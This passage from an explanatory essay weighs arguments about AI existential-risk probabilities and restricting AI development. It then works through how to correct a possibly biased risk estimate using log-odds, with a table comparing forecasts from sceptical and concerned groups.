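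Declining to restrict AI also relies on a probability estimate, at least implicitly. If a restriction would do 1 unit of harm and remove a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000 units, a government that weighs only harms and benefits should refuse it only if it thinks the risk is below 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their rule about freedom doesn't depend on any probability, but then the rule is a value judgment about which mistake is worse. Rudner's drug example supports the opposite judgment, because we demand strong evidence that a drug is safe.

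They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This compares the risk with and without restrictions, so it is a judgment about probabilities even without numbers. One commenter asks how they can be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable, and suggests that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. A cheap measure that removes a twentieth of the risk may be worthwhile at almost any estimate, but someone who puts the risk at 20% would still face 19% afterwards.

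Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy view depends partly on how soon they expect AI to match human intelligence. Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated a 96% chance that this would happen before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by exam results, a definition they considered too weak to mean much for policy. They write that if they had thought AI was that likely to match people in a fuller sense by then, they would have supported making the safe transition to it a global priority.

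*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a single extinction probability can be informative if it comes with a clear time period, definition of extinction and set of assumptions. It adds that when nobody can estimate the probability precisely, researchers can still look for measures that work under a wide range of conditions.

### Correcting a biased estimate

A listener who suspects bias can adjust the number instead of ignoring it. Log-odds are useful for this because adding a fixed amount to them multiplies the odds by the same factor at any probability. Suppose a speaker's wishes have added 1 to her log-odds, which multiplies her odds by e, or about 2.72. If she says 20%, her stated odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Removing the bias gives odds of 0.25/2.72 = 0.092, or a probability of about 8%.

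If someone's wishes have lowered his log-odds by 1, the correction raises his estimate instead. If he says 0.1%, his odds are about 0.001. Multiplying them by 2.72 gives a probability of about 0.27%.

The calculation also shows how much bias it would take to explain a large disagreement. In the 2023 project that paired sceptics with people worried about AI, the groups' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. The difference in log-odds is

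ln(0.2/0.8) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −1.39 + 6.72 ≈ 5.3,

which is a factor of about 208 in the odds. The table shows what would remain of the gap if both groups were equally biased in opposite directions.

| Bias in each group (log-odds) | Concerned group's 20% becomes | Sceptics' 0.12% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.88% |
| 2.67 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

For bias alone to explain the disagreement, each group's odds would have to be off by a factor of about 14, or one group's by the full factor of 208. The effects measured in experiments are much smaller. The difference between 37.2% and 45.7% in the £5 game is 0.35 in log-odds, about a fifteenth of the gap. The change of wording that raised AI researchers' median estimate from 5% to 10% produced a shift of about 0.75 in log-odds.

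These comparisons don't rule out a larger bias about extinction. The players could calculate the answer and had only £5 to lose, while people who have worked on AI for years may have let their wishes influence many separate judgments. But different starting beliefs can produce a gap of this size without any bias.

Choosing the correction is the hardest part because nobody has measured the bias in any individual's estimate of AI risk. Even the direction of the bias can be unclear. If Coxon is right that some executives understate their fears in public, an executive's stated 20% may need correcting upwards, and a shift of 1 in natural log-odds would raise it to about 40%.

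A listener can also introduce bias by correcting only the estimates she dislikes. A supporter of a pause might raise the sceptics' estimate by 2 in natural log-odds, from 0.12% to 0.88%, and leave the concerned group's at 20%. An opponent might leave the sceptics' estimate alone and lower the concerned group's by the same amount, to 3.3%. They could avoid this by agreeing on a correction for each kind of motive before they see the estimates.
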